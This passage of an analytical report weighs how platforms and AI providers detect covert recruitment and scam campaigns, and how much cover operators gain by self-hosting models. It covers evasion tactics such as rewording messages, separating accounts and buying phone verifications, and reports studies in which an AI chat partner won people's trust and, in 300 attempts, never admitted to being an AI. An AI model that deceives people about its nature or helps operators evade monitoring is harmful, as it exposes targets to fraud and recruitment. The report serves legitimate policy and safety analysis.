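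An operator can avoid the weaknesses of new accounts by taking over old ones. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an additional device and copied their conversations. The group suppressed read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice. A recruiter with the same access could instead write to the victims' contacts under a name they already trust. WhatsApp says it warns users when a request to link a device looks suspicious.

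Some platform signals do depend on the text. A platform can easily spot the same sentence in 1,500 chats, but an operator can avoid this by having a language model reword it each time. Even a small model on a home computer can do this, so the operator keeps the advantage after leaving a hosted service. Self-hosting may create new clues if the weaker model leaves stray notes in its messages or gets a dialect wrong.

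Rewording also doesn't hide which accounts are working together. A commercial influence operation in Israel used a model to write comments suited to each post, then published them from clusters of fake accounts to make its main accounts look popular. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. Every influence network in Meta's report used some form of generative AI, and Meta says it found them through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts.

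Two Iranian networks in the same report tried to remove those links. One used fresh devices and proxy servers to keep its accounts from overlapping, and the other gave each of its fake news brands separate operators and devices. Meta still found both, although it doesn't say which mistake exposed them or how long they had been running.

### How much do platforms catch?

In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Its automated systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. The quarterly total has ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion since late 2024, while the share found automatically has stayed above 99%.

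The 99.9% is the share of the fake accounts Meta acted against that its own systems found before users reported them. It doesn't count the fake accounts Meta missed, so it would be the same if there were another 500 million of them. The remaining 0.1% is about 1.1 million accounts in three months that users reported first. Most of the 1.1 billion accounts were probably crude and made in bulk, so the total is little evidence of how well Meta would detect a recruiter with five carefully prepared profiles.

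An experiment on Reddit gives some idea of what a small, patient operation can do. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it, without the users or moderators knowing. The accounts' personas included a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

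Reddit said it learned of the experiment only after it had ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. It then banned all the accounts involved. Its systems may have removed individual accounts earlier as ordinary spam, but for about four months Reddit evidently didn't recognise that the accounts belonged to a single operation.

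The accounts were probably hard to detect because they did so little. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments, or about 15 a day. Sources disagree on how many accounts wrote them. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives 13, while Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, refers to dozens. Even with 13 accounts, each would have posted only slightly more than once a day:

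1,783 / (120 × 13) ≈ 1.1

The researchers also read the comments before posting them, which would have removed the obvious mistakes. And they chose a forum where strangers are supposed to argue with each other, so nothing about the contacts was unusual.

A recruiter who copied this pace would need about 45 accounts, because the courier campaign approaches fifty new people a day and each account would reach only 1.1. The recruiter would also have to move from public comments to private requests for names and bank details, which the researchers never did. The experiment therefore shows that a platform can miss a few slow accounts for months, but not that a recruiter could use them to recruit thirty couriers.

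### Public networks, job sites, dating apps and encrypted chats

Recruiters are easiest to find on public networks if they have to say whom they work for. In September 2025, Meta disabled about 1,600 accounts, Pages and groups belonging to a terrorist organization on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, even though the organization had spread its accounts over many devices. Some of the accounts appeared to be used to recruit fighters, including through direct messages to young people on Messenger.

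Terrorist recruiters have to display their allegiance to attract sympathisers, and Meta has built a system that looks for the ways one group's members do this. Meta also uses AI to recognise images. When it removed roughly 450 accounts and other assets belonging to a separatist group in Pakistan, that software had been the first to identify most of them. A covert recruiter displays no flag or slogan to recognise. The courier campaign's dispatchers, for example, would post pictures of bicycles and parcels, as a real delivery firm might.

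A platform can also warn people after it removes a recruiter, because it knows who was in contact with whom. Meta messaged about 130,000 younger users in Pakistan who were connected to the disabled terrorist accounts. A provider usually has no way to contact a target, even though it may have read everything the target wrote. If a platform warned everyone the dispatchers had written to, some people who had already agreed to carry a parcel might change their minds.

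Sometimes recruits seek out the group themselves. The Yahoo Boys, a loose criminal network based mainly in Nigeria, commit romance fraud and sexual extortion. People who want to join search social media for the network's instruction manuals, using slang that outsiders would be unlikely to know. Meta blocks the results of these searches and offers a conversation with an educational chatbot instead. A model provider would not see this stage of recruitment, because searching social media doesn't require a model.

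Contacting strangers is a much weaker signal on a job site, because employers are there to do that. The site has to depend more on checking that the employer exists and on noticing when several companies share a phone number or bank account. The fictional delivery firm might fail the first check, but a recruiter who had registered a real company or taken over a real employer's account could pass it.

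Dating apps have the same difficulty verifying strangers, and they have fewer documents to check. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship before asking the victim to invest. Workers interviewed for the study described setting up profiles with purchased identities. The paper also reports that scam operations routinely use face-swapping software for short "verification" video calls. An app that asks for a photograph can therefore reject some false profiles but can't be sure that the rest are genuine.

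The dating app's safeguards often cover only the start of the conversation, because scammers soon try to move promising targets to an encrypted messaging service, supposedly for privacy. The courier campaign could do the same by asking applicants to continue on WhatsApp, as many honest employers do.

Once the chat is end-to-end encrypted, WhatsApp can examine only the accounts and their behaviour until a user reports someone. It then receives up to five of the latest messages from that person or group. In a courier's chat, those might be a street name, a time, a thumbs-up and a reminder to bring a bag. The offer of payment and the instruction not to ask who sent the parcel could be much earlier in the chat.

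Encryption hides a scam centre less well than a small campaign, because a centre employs many people to write to many targets. Someone recruiting five informants could generate much less traffic.

Satisfied recruits are also the least likely to report a recruiter. Meta found that people often took the fake prize posts for harmless junk and might never report them. Many victims of the fake animal-rescue charities Meta described didn't know they had lost anything, because donors expect nothing in return. A courier who receives the promised money has even less reason to complain, and an informant who reported the recruiter might have to explain their own conduct.

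People in Southeast Asia who receive a suspicious message can forward it on WhatsApp or Messenger to Sago, a chatbot that Mythos Labs runs to assess such messages. Fraudulent job offers were the most common scam that users brought to it, ahead of investment and romance scams. Its assessments could protect people from a recruiter whom no company has noticed. But Mythos Labs doesn't share users' data with Meta, so forwarding an offer to Sago doesn't by itself help WhatsApp find the sender.

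### Will the target or a filter notice?

On an encrypted service, detection depends largely on whether the target becomes suspicious. Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 people, most of them from a university community, who chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for a week. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. The other was a university staff member with six hours' training in romance scammers' methods. Both followed similar instructions to build trust without romance, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

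About 46% of participants installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended, or roughly ten people and four people. Participants also trusted the AI more on the study's combined scale. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study had so few people and the two partners recommended different apps. The researchers told participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Real scammers have months of practice and may do better than the study's trained staff.

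The agent used two hosted models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and GPT-4o summarised earlier days and took over during outages. Other software split long replies into short ones, added small typos and waited a few minutes before answering. An operator could use the same software with a self-hosted model, although the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model would win as much trust.

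Some participants suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When it forgot someone's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Apparently there were clues, but people gave them little weight while they were enjoying the conversation.

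Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI wouldn't have helped. The researchers gave their standing instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", twenty times. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. An operator therefore didn't need a modified open-weight model to conceal that the partner was an AI.

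The same study tested whether software could recognise the scam from its text. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, which covered the friendly stages but not the theft, and 250 conversations of each of three other types. They ran every conversation through three moderation filters that AI companies offer to developers. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

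| Type of conversation | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was for the wrong reason, so the 18.8% for OpenAI's filter is not a partial success. In one case, the filter flagged a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore put the true detection rate at zero for all three filters.

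That result reflects the text being tested more than the companies. OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to find abusive language, and the conversations the researchers wrote contained none. The test also didn't include a provider's investigators or WhatsApp's account checks. But the result does show why a platform gains little from reading a recruiter's friendly messages one at a time. Llama Guard caught tax scams because they contain threats and demands, which are absent from a polite offer of parcel work.

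The study recommends looking at how a whole conversation develops, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. The equivalent for couriers might be a friendly job offer that moves quickly to bank details and secrecy. A dating app that can read its users' messages could look for this pattern. WhatsApp can't read them, so there the check could be run only by the provider of a hosted model or on the target's own phone. If the operator self-hosts the model, only the phone is left.

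### Who tips off whom?

WhatsApp can't read its users' chats, but it supplied the lead for OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network, which OpenAI made public in July 2026. OpenAI doesn't say what the lead contained. Once OpenAI had found the network's ChatGPT accounts, it could read the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT, which WhatsApp couldn't see. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write and translate conversations with targets, and to forge passports, legal notices and confirmations of stock purchases. Their messages suggested that they may have dealt with hundreds of people.

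The network also used ChatGPT to create social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reporting has often linked to scam compounds. The advertisements promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. Other users in the network kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish what had happened to any particular worker, but the messages fitted a pattern in which criminals lure people with job offers and then force them to run scams.

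OpenAI banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities. If the scammers had used a self-hosted model, WhatsApp could still have acted on whatever first made it suspicious, and anyone could still have seen the job advertisements. But the records of debts and escape attempts would probably have stayed on the scammers' computers. Those records were no use for blocking a WhatsApp account, but would matter a great deal to the police or to an organisation trying to free the workers.

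Scam centres have given OpenAI many chances to find this sort of evidence. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI between late 2024 and 2025, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty said they were told to reach it through a VPN. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear is a reason to avoid a Chinese company's servers, but a downloaded model needn't send anything to its developer. If managers realise this, OpenAI could lose sight of some of these operations.

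Providers also pass leads to platforms. Meta found one Russian network after reviewing information from OpenAI. Its operators had invented an "International Burke Institute", supposedly an academic body in Israel, with AI-generated analysts who spoke to the camera in short videos. Meta removed 24 accounts and Pages, which had only a few hundred followers. A network this small produces few of the signals that exposed the half-million accounts, so OpenAI's help was probably more useful here.

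The other exchanges described in earlier sections depended on the provider having evidence to find. OpenAI's tip about a Kenyan operator and outside researchers' tip about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic were useful to Anthropic because both operators were using Claude. If either operator had run a model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had nothing to search. The researchers could still have gone to the social networks, which could have removed the posts but not shown how the operator had planned them.

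Apple and Google could use a tip about the dating apps differently, because they can remove an app from their stores. Anthropic knew about the component meant for the app stores' reviewers because the studio had used Claude for programming, so moving only the chat personas to a self-hosted model wouldn't have hidden that component.

Platforms also get leads from many organisations other than AI providers. A US centre that deals with fraud against older people gave Meta a list of suspicious email addresses, which led Meta to more than 2,000 accounts run mainly from Ghana and Nigeria. Most of what those accounts did on Facebook and Instagram was preparation, and Meta says the centre's information gave it the context to act before the fraud took place. Another partner supplied a set of advertising accounts that led Meta to more than 10,000 accounts and other assets aimed at people seeking government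 benefits. Meta exchanges information with more than 95 partners.

In May 2026, several companies and police forces acted against scam centres at the same time, using measures that did not require knowing which model the scammers used. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups before and during the operation. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze over $3 million, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet terminals, and the Thai police arrested 63 people.

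### Are the two kinds of detection independent?

If platforms and providers found campaigns independently, losing the provider would be easy to account for. Take 100 campaigns on hosted models, and suppose that the platform would find 50 of them without help and the provider 40. These numbers are invented. With independent detection, 20 campaigns would appear on both lists, and the two companies together would find 70:

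50 + 40 − (100 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 70

If all 100 operators self-hosted, the platform would still find its 50, but 20 more campaigns would escape than before. The two lists might overlap much more, though, because an operator who reuses one phone for every dispatcher may well use one payment card for every model account. If 35 campaigns appeared on both lists, the companies together would find only 55, and self-hosting would let just five more escape.

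Some of this overlap is likely because large scam centres create a lot of traffic both on platforms and on hosted models. But a platform looks mainly at accounts and contacts, while a provider can read the operator's plan, so each should catch some operators the other misses. In the Syrian case, for example, only Anthropic could see the ranked list of targets. No published data show how large the overlap is.

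Tips make detection less independent in another way. If the companies shared no information, the platform in the example would act on the 50 campaigns it found itself, whether or not the operators self-hosted. If the provider always passed on what it knew, the platform could act on all 70, and self-hosting would reduce that total to 50. So the better the companies cooperate, the more an operator gains by leaving the provider, even though the platform's own detection hasn't changed.

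Companies may also find some campaigns only by combining evidence. WhatsApp might notice an account that writes to slightly too many strangers, and OpenAI might notice a customer who translates an unusual number of job offers. Together, these observations might justify a ban that neither would justify alone. The 70 in the example excludes these campaigns, all of which would escape detection if the operators self-hosted.

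Meta's report presents nine influence operations as individual case studies and explains how four were discovered. Meta found three through its own investigations and one with information from OpenAI. It credits no AI company with any of the leads in its fraud cases. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often platforms need a provider's help, and Meta chose which ones to publish, but they suggest that tips from providers are useful, though platforms usually discover operations without them.

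Detecting recruitment may depend more on model providers than detecting fraud does. People who lose money to fraud complain to banks and fraud centres, which can pass those complaints to a platform. A paid courier or informant has lost nothing yet, so platforms are likely to receive fewer complaints about recruitment.

### When no provider has the other half

Without the provider's help, a platform still has its registration data, device records and contact patterns. These should be enough to detect most campaigns that need thousands of targets, because the operator has to create many accounts and message many people. In these cases, the provider mainly helps explain what the platform has already detected.

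Losing the provider's help matters more to the platform when the campaign is small. Someone who wants five informants can write to a few people a week from an old account on its own device, and the number of contacts will look ordinary. A provider could still recognise that campaign from a single request to rank the targets by debt. If the model is self-hosted, no provider sees that request, and the platform has to find the recruiter without knowing about it.

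Even a large campaign is harder to piece together when it spans several platforms. In the "Wrong Number" scam, OpenAI saw translations from several stages, while the phone company, WhatsApp and Telegram could each see only their own part. If the scammers had used a self-hosted model, those three companies would each have had to notice something wrong, then realise they were looking at the same people.

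The loss is greatest on encrypted services. When a recruiter uses a hosted model to answer WhatsApp messages, the model's provider may be the only company that can read them. If the recruiter self-hosts, no company can read them, and the target's phone holds the only copy outside the recruiter's control. WhatsApp may then have no way to learn what the recruiter is asking for unless a target reports the chat, which sends it at most the last five messages.

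## Which obstacles remain wherever the model runs?

Wherever the model runs, a recruiter still has to register accounts, get strangers to answer, convince them that a real person is writing, pay them, and rely on them to do the job without getting caught. Some of these obstacles are much harder to overcome than others, and the first, registering accounts, is among the easiest.

### Phone numbers and identity documents

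Most platforms text a code to a phone before they open an account, so each of the courier campaign's dispatchers needs a working number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell this step to anyone who asks. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what they charge on more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the research paper behind the index, covers 197 countries. These are average prices per verification for the year to July 2025:

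| Country, across platforms | Price | Platform, across countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | LinkedIn, TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | Instagram, X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are expensive partly because users can see where a contact's number comes from, so a dispatcher writing to people in Manchester needs a British number. A Facebook account registered in Russia, by contrast, can pass as American. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, which the researchers think reflects demand from influence operations.

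Even so, fifty WhatsApp verifications would cost the courier campaign only about $51 if every purchase succeeded. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, the campaign would pay about $243 if it were also charged for failures. Neither figure includes the cost of replacing accounts that WhatsApp later closes.

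Identity documents cost far more than phone numbers. The purchased identities behind many romance scammers' profiles cost $70 to $100 each, according to Gressel and colleagues. Fifty would cost $3,500 to $5,000, a significant expense for a small group. A dating app or job site that checks documents therefore imposes a much larger cost than one that only sends a verification text.

Someone who uses a language model to write life stories for fifty fake dispatchers still needs fifty phone numbers to register their accounts. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says generative AI helps bots adapt their messages and seem more human. That makes each fake account more useful but no cheaper to register.

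Governments have more influence over the price. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, though the study's data are too early to show any effect. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications but continued to sell those of other countries.

### Getting strangers to answer

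Russian recruiters have looked for saboteurs by posting advertisements on Telegram. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, calls this "trash fishing" because so few people respond, and adds that it costs very little. In ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash*, the Israeli legal correspondent Gilad Cohen similarly describes Iran's recruiters as fishing with a net rather than a rod. Neither source gives a reply rate, so the courier campaign's figure of one in fifty remains a guess.

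The nearest thing to a measurement comes from RentAHuman, a job marketplace launched in February 2026 so that AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) could hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 listings from the site, which had drawn about 569,000 views and 29,953 applications, or one application for every 19 views. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of applications as 50,953, which would be one for every 11 views. People browsing the site were presumably looking for work, so unsolicited messages from a stranger should get a lower response rate.

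On either count, applications outnumbered the 12,049 places on offer, so a lack of willing people did not limit hiring. The authors give a fill rate of 0.8%, although their count of 295 filled places would make it 2.4%. They suspect that many posters collected free work from applicants and never hired them. One author tested this by applying to follow an Instagram page for money. The author followed the page and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

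Platforms can make low reply rates more costly by limiting unanswered messages. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) dates one such test to October 2025. Under the test, every message counts towards a monthly limit unless the recipient responds, according to 9to5Mac, but Meta didn't disclose the limit. Suppose it were 30 messages and one target in ten replied. Of the 1,500 people the courier campaign has to approach, 1,350 would not answer, so the campaign would need 45 accounts:

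1,350 / 30 = 45

At $1.02 each, the 45 accounts would cost about $46. A commenter at MacRumors also objected that senders who reach the limit will open new accounts. The limit would be a serious obstacle only if WhatsApp also recognised that the accounts belonged together, using the device and contact records described in the previous section.

The limit applies equally to messages from Claude, a self-hosted model or a person. AI also weakens this obstacle by reducing the labour needed to keep pursuing slow or doubtful targets. The scammers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed drop people who reply infrequently or remain suspicious, because building trust takes so much labour. A model can wait three days for an answer using almost no resources. It may therefore win over some people whom a human recruiter would have given up on, though nobody has measured how many.

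Some people who do answer will lose interest. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew, mostly because it took too much time or they weren't interested enough. They had volunteered and were receiving a small payment. A recruiter who lost people at the same rate would need to start with 44 to have 30 left after a week. The comparison is loose, since participants had to chat for at least half an hour a day and were offered no job at the end.

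### Proving that somebody is there

A doubtful target can ask for a video call, and the dating-app studio had to hire people for these calls. Anthropic reports that the studio's software could also play pre-recorded "video" when no worker was available. A recording can't answer questions, though it might satisfy someone who only wants to see a face.

Face-swapping software is weakening this obstacle. At least 75% of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using synthetic faces or voices. One worker could use the software to appear as many dispatchers, but the campaign would still need that worker, because a real person speaks behind the altered face.

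Scam companies also keep people for the most delicate conversations, in which they persuade victims to pay. All 145 insiders in the study said that senior specialists handled this task, and the researchers expect that to continue even if models take over the earlier chats. In a Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, mostly by text. If models replaced all of these workers, roughly 39 people would remain to run the division, launder the money and persuade victims to pay.

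Some recruits or their recruiters want to meet in person. *Israeli indicted for spying for Iran after meeting agents in Turkey* (Cohen and Saban, 2025) describes a defendant who met two members of the Iranian regime in Turkey in 2024, then kept in contact with an Iranian agent through Telegram and sent information on request. A state can pay for the journey and send officials to the meeting, but a small group would have to send one of its own members, whom the recruit could later describe to the police.

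A recruiter who already knows the target has less to prove. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, covers people who carried out sabotage and similar attacks for Russia. Recruitment of Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory commonly began with a message from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. A model could help write such a message, but it could not supply the recruiter's shared past with the target.

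Many recruits don't ask for proof of who is hiring them. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 listings labelled the poster "human", including every one that arrived through an interface meant for software. Applicants couldn't reliably tell who was hiring them, but thousands applied anyway. People probably want more reassurance before they hand over savings or betray a friend than before they take a $25 job. Requests for a video call may therefore be an occasional nuisance for the courier campaign, but a recruiter of informants would face them much more often.

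### Paying people

Money is the main thing these campaigns offer. ICCT counts 172 people involved in Russian operations in Europe, and all but one were willing to act for money, including people who also supported the Kremlin. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026), a commentary by an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, argues that Europe's response should therefore focus on money.

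Moving the model to a home computer does not reduce workers' wages, which could easily be the largest expense of a small campaign. Individual payments are often small. The median listing on RentAHuman offered $25 per worker, and people who travelled to another country to carry out an operation for Russia typically received a few hundred euros. At the RentAHuman median, one round of parcels would cost the courier campaign $750, about fifteen times as much as its fifty WhatsApp verifications. At €300 per courier, the round would cost €9,000.

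Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and many gig platforms also check who their customers are. People pay to get around these checks, which suggests that they are a real obstacle. A poster on RentAHuman offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, almost 600 times the average price of an American phone verification, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar regard this offer as an attempt to recruit money mules. But other posters offered only $3 to $5 for opening a cryptocurrency exchange account that required an identity check, so the usual price is very uncertain.

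An operator who pays through a recruit's account involves one more person who might talk, and that recruit's name is on the records. Cryptocurrency avoids a bank transfer, but a recruit usually has to exchange it before spending it in a shop. Iran's recruiters in Israel still use it. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* reports that a 14-year-old received about $1,170 this way. None of these sources measures how often a bank or exchange stops a payment to a recruit, or how often a payment leads the police to one.

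Gig platforms can catch some campaigns from the listing itself. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as a search for instructions to continue on WhatsApp or Telegram. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was harmless. However, they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, and many of the abusive ones were crude. A listing that only asked someone to collect a parcel and carry it across town would probably pass.

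AI may make the hiring itself easier. About a third of the listings on RentAHuman came through interfaces meant for software. One account, "Clawdia", posted a job delivering a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, which is close to what the courier campaign does. A person may have been directing the account, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone made the delivery. If software posted the job by itself, the operator didn't have to write the listing, but still needed an account and money to pay the courier.

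### Will the recruit do the job?

The best records of people taking jobs from strangers online concern sabotage in Europe and spying in Israel. These jobs were more dangerous than carrying a parcel, and governments were behind them.

None of these cases has been proven to involve AI. ICCT describes human handlers, friends, prison contacts and Telegram channels, and doesn't mention AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, attributes much of the recruitment to people who had signed up soldiers in poor regions of Russia for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. One Telegram channel told readers to contact an account called "Privet Bot", but the name doesn't show that a language model was answering.

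ICCT and its partner GLOBSEC, a think tank, have identified 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks* breaks down the first 110, which came from an earlier report, ICCT's *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*. The perpetrators carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 21. The resulting success rate of 81% excludes any recruit who took the first payment and disappeared, because that would leave no incident to count. It also excludes successful attacks that were never attributed. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but could seldom attribute them because they rarely identified the perpetrators.

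Recruits sometimes fail to carry out the attack. In September 2024, Russian military intelligence sent two pairs of men, one after the other, to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's army. The second pair couldn't get it to ignite. The network also had to recruit a Cuban citizen to inspect the damage. In a different case, after a hired arsonist failed, the handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group for targeting the same house and lied about who lived there.

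Recruiters often start people on very small tasks for very little money, then increase both, so a recruit who drops out early costs them little. Those who stay can be useful for a long time. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 such recruits in Europe, found that Russian intelligence reused them quite frequently. According to Leiden University, over a third took part in more than one operation, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. The popular term "disposable agents" is misleading for recruits who are reused.

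Unreliable recruits are not a problem for every campaign, and some recruits do a lot of work before anyone stops them. ynet's *7 Israelis arrested in crackdown on Iranian spy ring* describes seven people who, according to the police, carried out about 600 missions for Iran in two years. They gathered information on military bases and on people whom Iran might want to harm.

About 90% of the perpetrators in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, and friends often brought each other in. Such referrals help a recruiter find people, but each additional person can boast, quarrel or confess.

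Where the model runs makes no difference once a courier is in the street with a parcel. Before then, a model could help recruiters somewhat by answering a nervous recruit's questions at any hour or keeping track of thirty couriers at once. It is unknown whether this would keep more recruits from dropping out, because people did this work in the documented campaigns.

### Arrests

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, publishes unusually specific figures. According to The Jerusalem Post, the service's annual report lists 25 Israelis and foreign residents indicted for spying for Iran in 2025 and 120 Iranian espionage incidents that the service thwarted. IBTimes UK reports at least 60 indictments since October 2023. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), drawing on a *Haaretz* investigation, reports at least 70 arrests. Recruiters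 had found nearly all of these suspects on social media, and none of the suspects had access to classified information.

Arrests on this scale have not stopped Iran from recruiting. The Shin Bet counted 400% more recruitment attempts in 2025 than in 2024. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but new cases have kept appearing. i24NEWS's *Two Ashkelon residents indicted for spying on behalf of Iranian intelligence* describes two people arrested in July 2026. An Iranian agent had allegedly told one of them to travel to Eilat and buy a phone with a good camera.

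The threat of arrest evidently doesn't deter every recruit either. In several Israeli cases, prosecutors say the defendants stayed in touch with foreign agents despite growing warning signs. ynet's *Spies among us* describes two men from Jerusalem who allegedly exchanged WhatsApp messages with a woman called Dania and kept sending her information after they learned that she belonged to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. JNS's *Israeli who served in secret IDF unit charged with espionage for Iran* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has since ordered proceedings to revoke the citizenship of people convicted of spying for Iran during the war. It is too early to tell whether this will deter anyone.

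The police usually catch recruits rather than operators. In September 2025, Serbian police arrested 11 people linked to provocations in France and Germany, including pig heads left outside mosques around Paris. A twelfth person, who had reportedly trained them, remains at large. In November, three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland and immediately returned to Belarus. About half of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data didn't live in the country they targeted, and ICCT thinks that using perpetrators from abroad makes capture less likely.

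Large scam operations run even less risk of being caught. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting.

An arrest hurts an operator more when it leads to other people. Wagner recruited a group of British nationals through its social media accounts in late 2023. European Pravda's *Media: Wagner Group recruiters shift focus to organised sabotage in Europe* (2026) reports that European agencies then gradually uncovered a wider network of Wagner's recruits. *Russia's low-level agents* found that the networks keep their members apart and put intermediaries between them and Russian intelligence. But careless officers sometimes contacted recruits directly, which exposed the connection.

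None of these arrests is known to have depended on an AI provider's records, so similar arrests could happen whether a campaign used Claude or a model on a laptop. AI may make operators safer by helping them recruit from abroad in languages they don't speak, as the operator in the Syrian case did. Russia and Iran had already recruited people abroad through messaging apps. CEPA's *Terrorism's Future* links Russia's use of recruits from social media to the expulsion of many of its experienced intelligence officers from Europe. Recruiting remotely was a substitute for having those officers there.

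### How strong is each obstacle, and for whom?

The table ranks the obstacles by how firmly the evidence shows their effect on a campaign, from most to least.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Effect on a small group | Effect on a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Dozens of indictments in Israel and many arrests in Europe | Can reach the operator and end the campaign | Loses recruits, while its officers usually stay out of reach |
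| Unreliable recruits | Two datasets on Russian operations and several documented failures | One failure can use up the money or expose everyone | Can send somebody else |
| Accounts | A year of prices in 197 countries | Tens of dollars for phone checks, thousands for identity documents | Negligible |
| Proof of a real person | One very large AI operation and interviews with scam workers | A member has to appear, or a hired stranger | Can send an official or pay for a meeting abroad |
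| Payment | Good figures for wages, very few for identity checks | Wages and a verified account may be hard to obtain | Wages are trivial, though recruits may still leave a trail |
| Few replies | Experts' impressions and one job marketplace | More accounts and more time | More accounts and more time, both easily affordable |

A high place in the table doesn't necessarily mean a large obstacle. The evidence on accounts is precise, but it shows that passing a phone check costs almost nothing. Payment ranks lower because nobody has published how often identity checks stop a recruiter, and better figures could move it up considerably. Low reply rates rank last because there is little data on them and because AI probably weakens this obstacle more than any other.

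State and criminal operators differ most clearly in their risk of arrest. Iran lost at least 25 recruits to indictments in 2025 but made many more attempts, because its officers were not the ones in court. The people behind the courier campaign may live in the same city as their couriers, and if one courier identifies them, police could arrest them the same week. A criminal group abroad has some of a state's protection from the police, but it has to earn back what it pays its recruits.

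## How much friction disappears when a campaign self-hosts?

How much self-hosting helps a recruiter depends on what the recruiter could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) introduced this comparison to the debate about open-weight models as "marginal risk", defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

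### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst also assesses how easily the defences could adapt and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, including scams and disinformation, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They add that the studies may still be right, but don't by themselves show that open models increased the risk.

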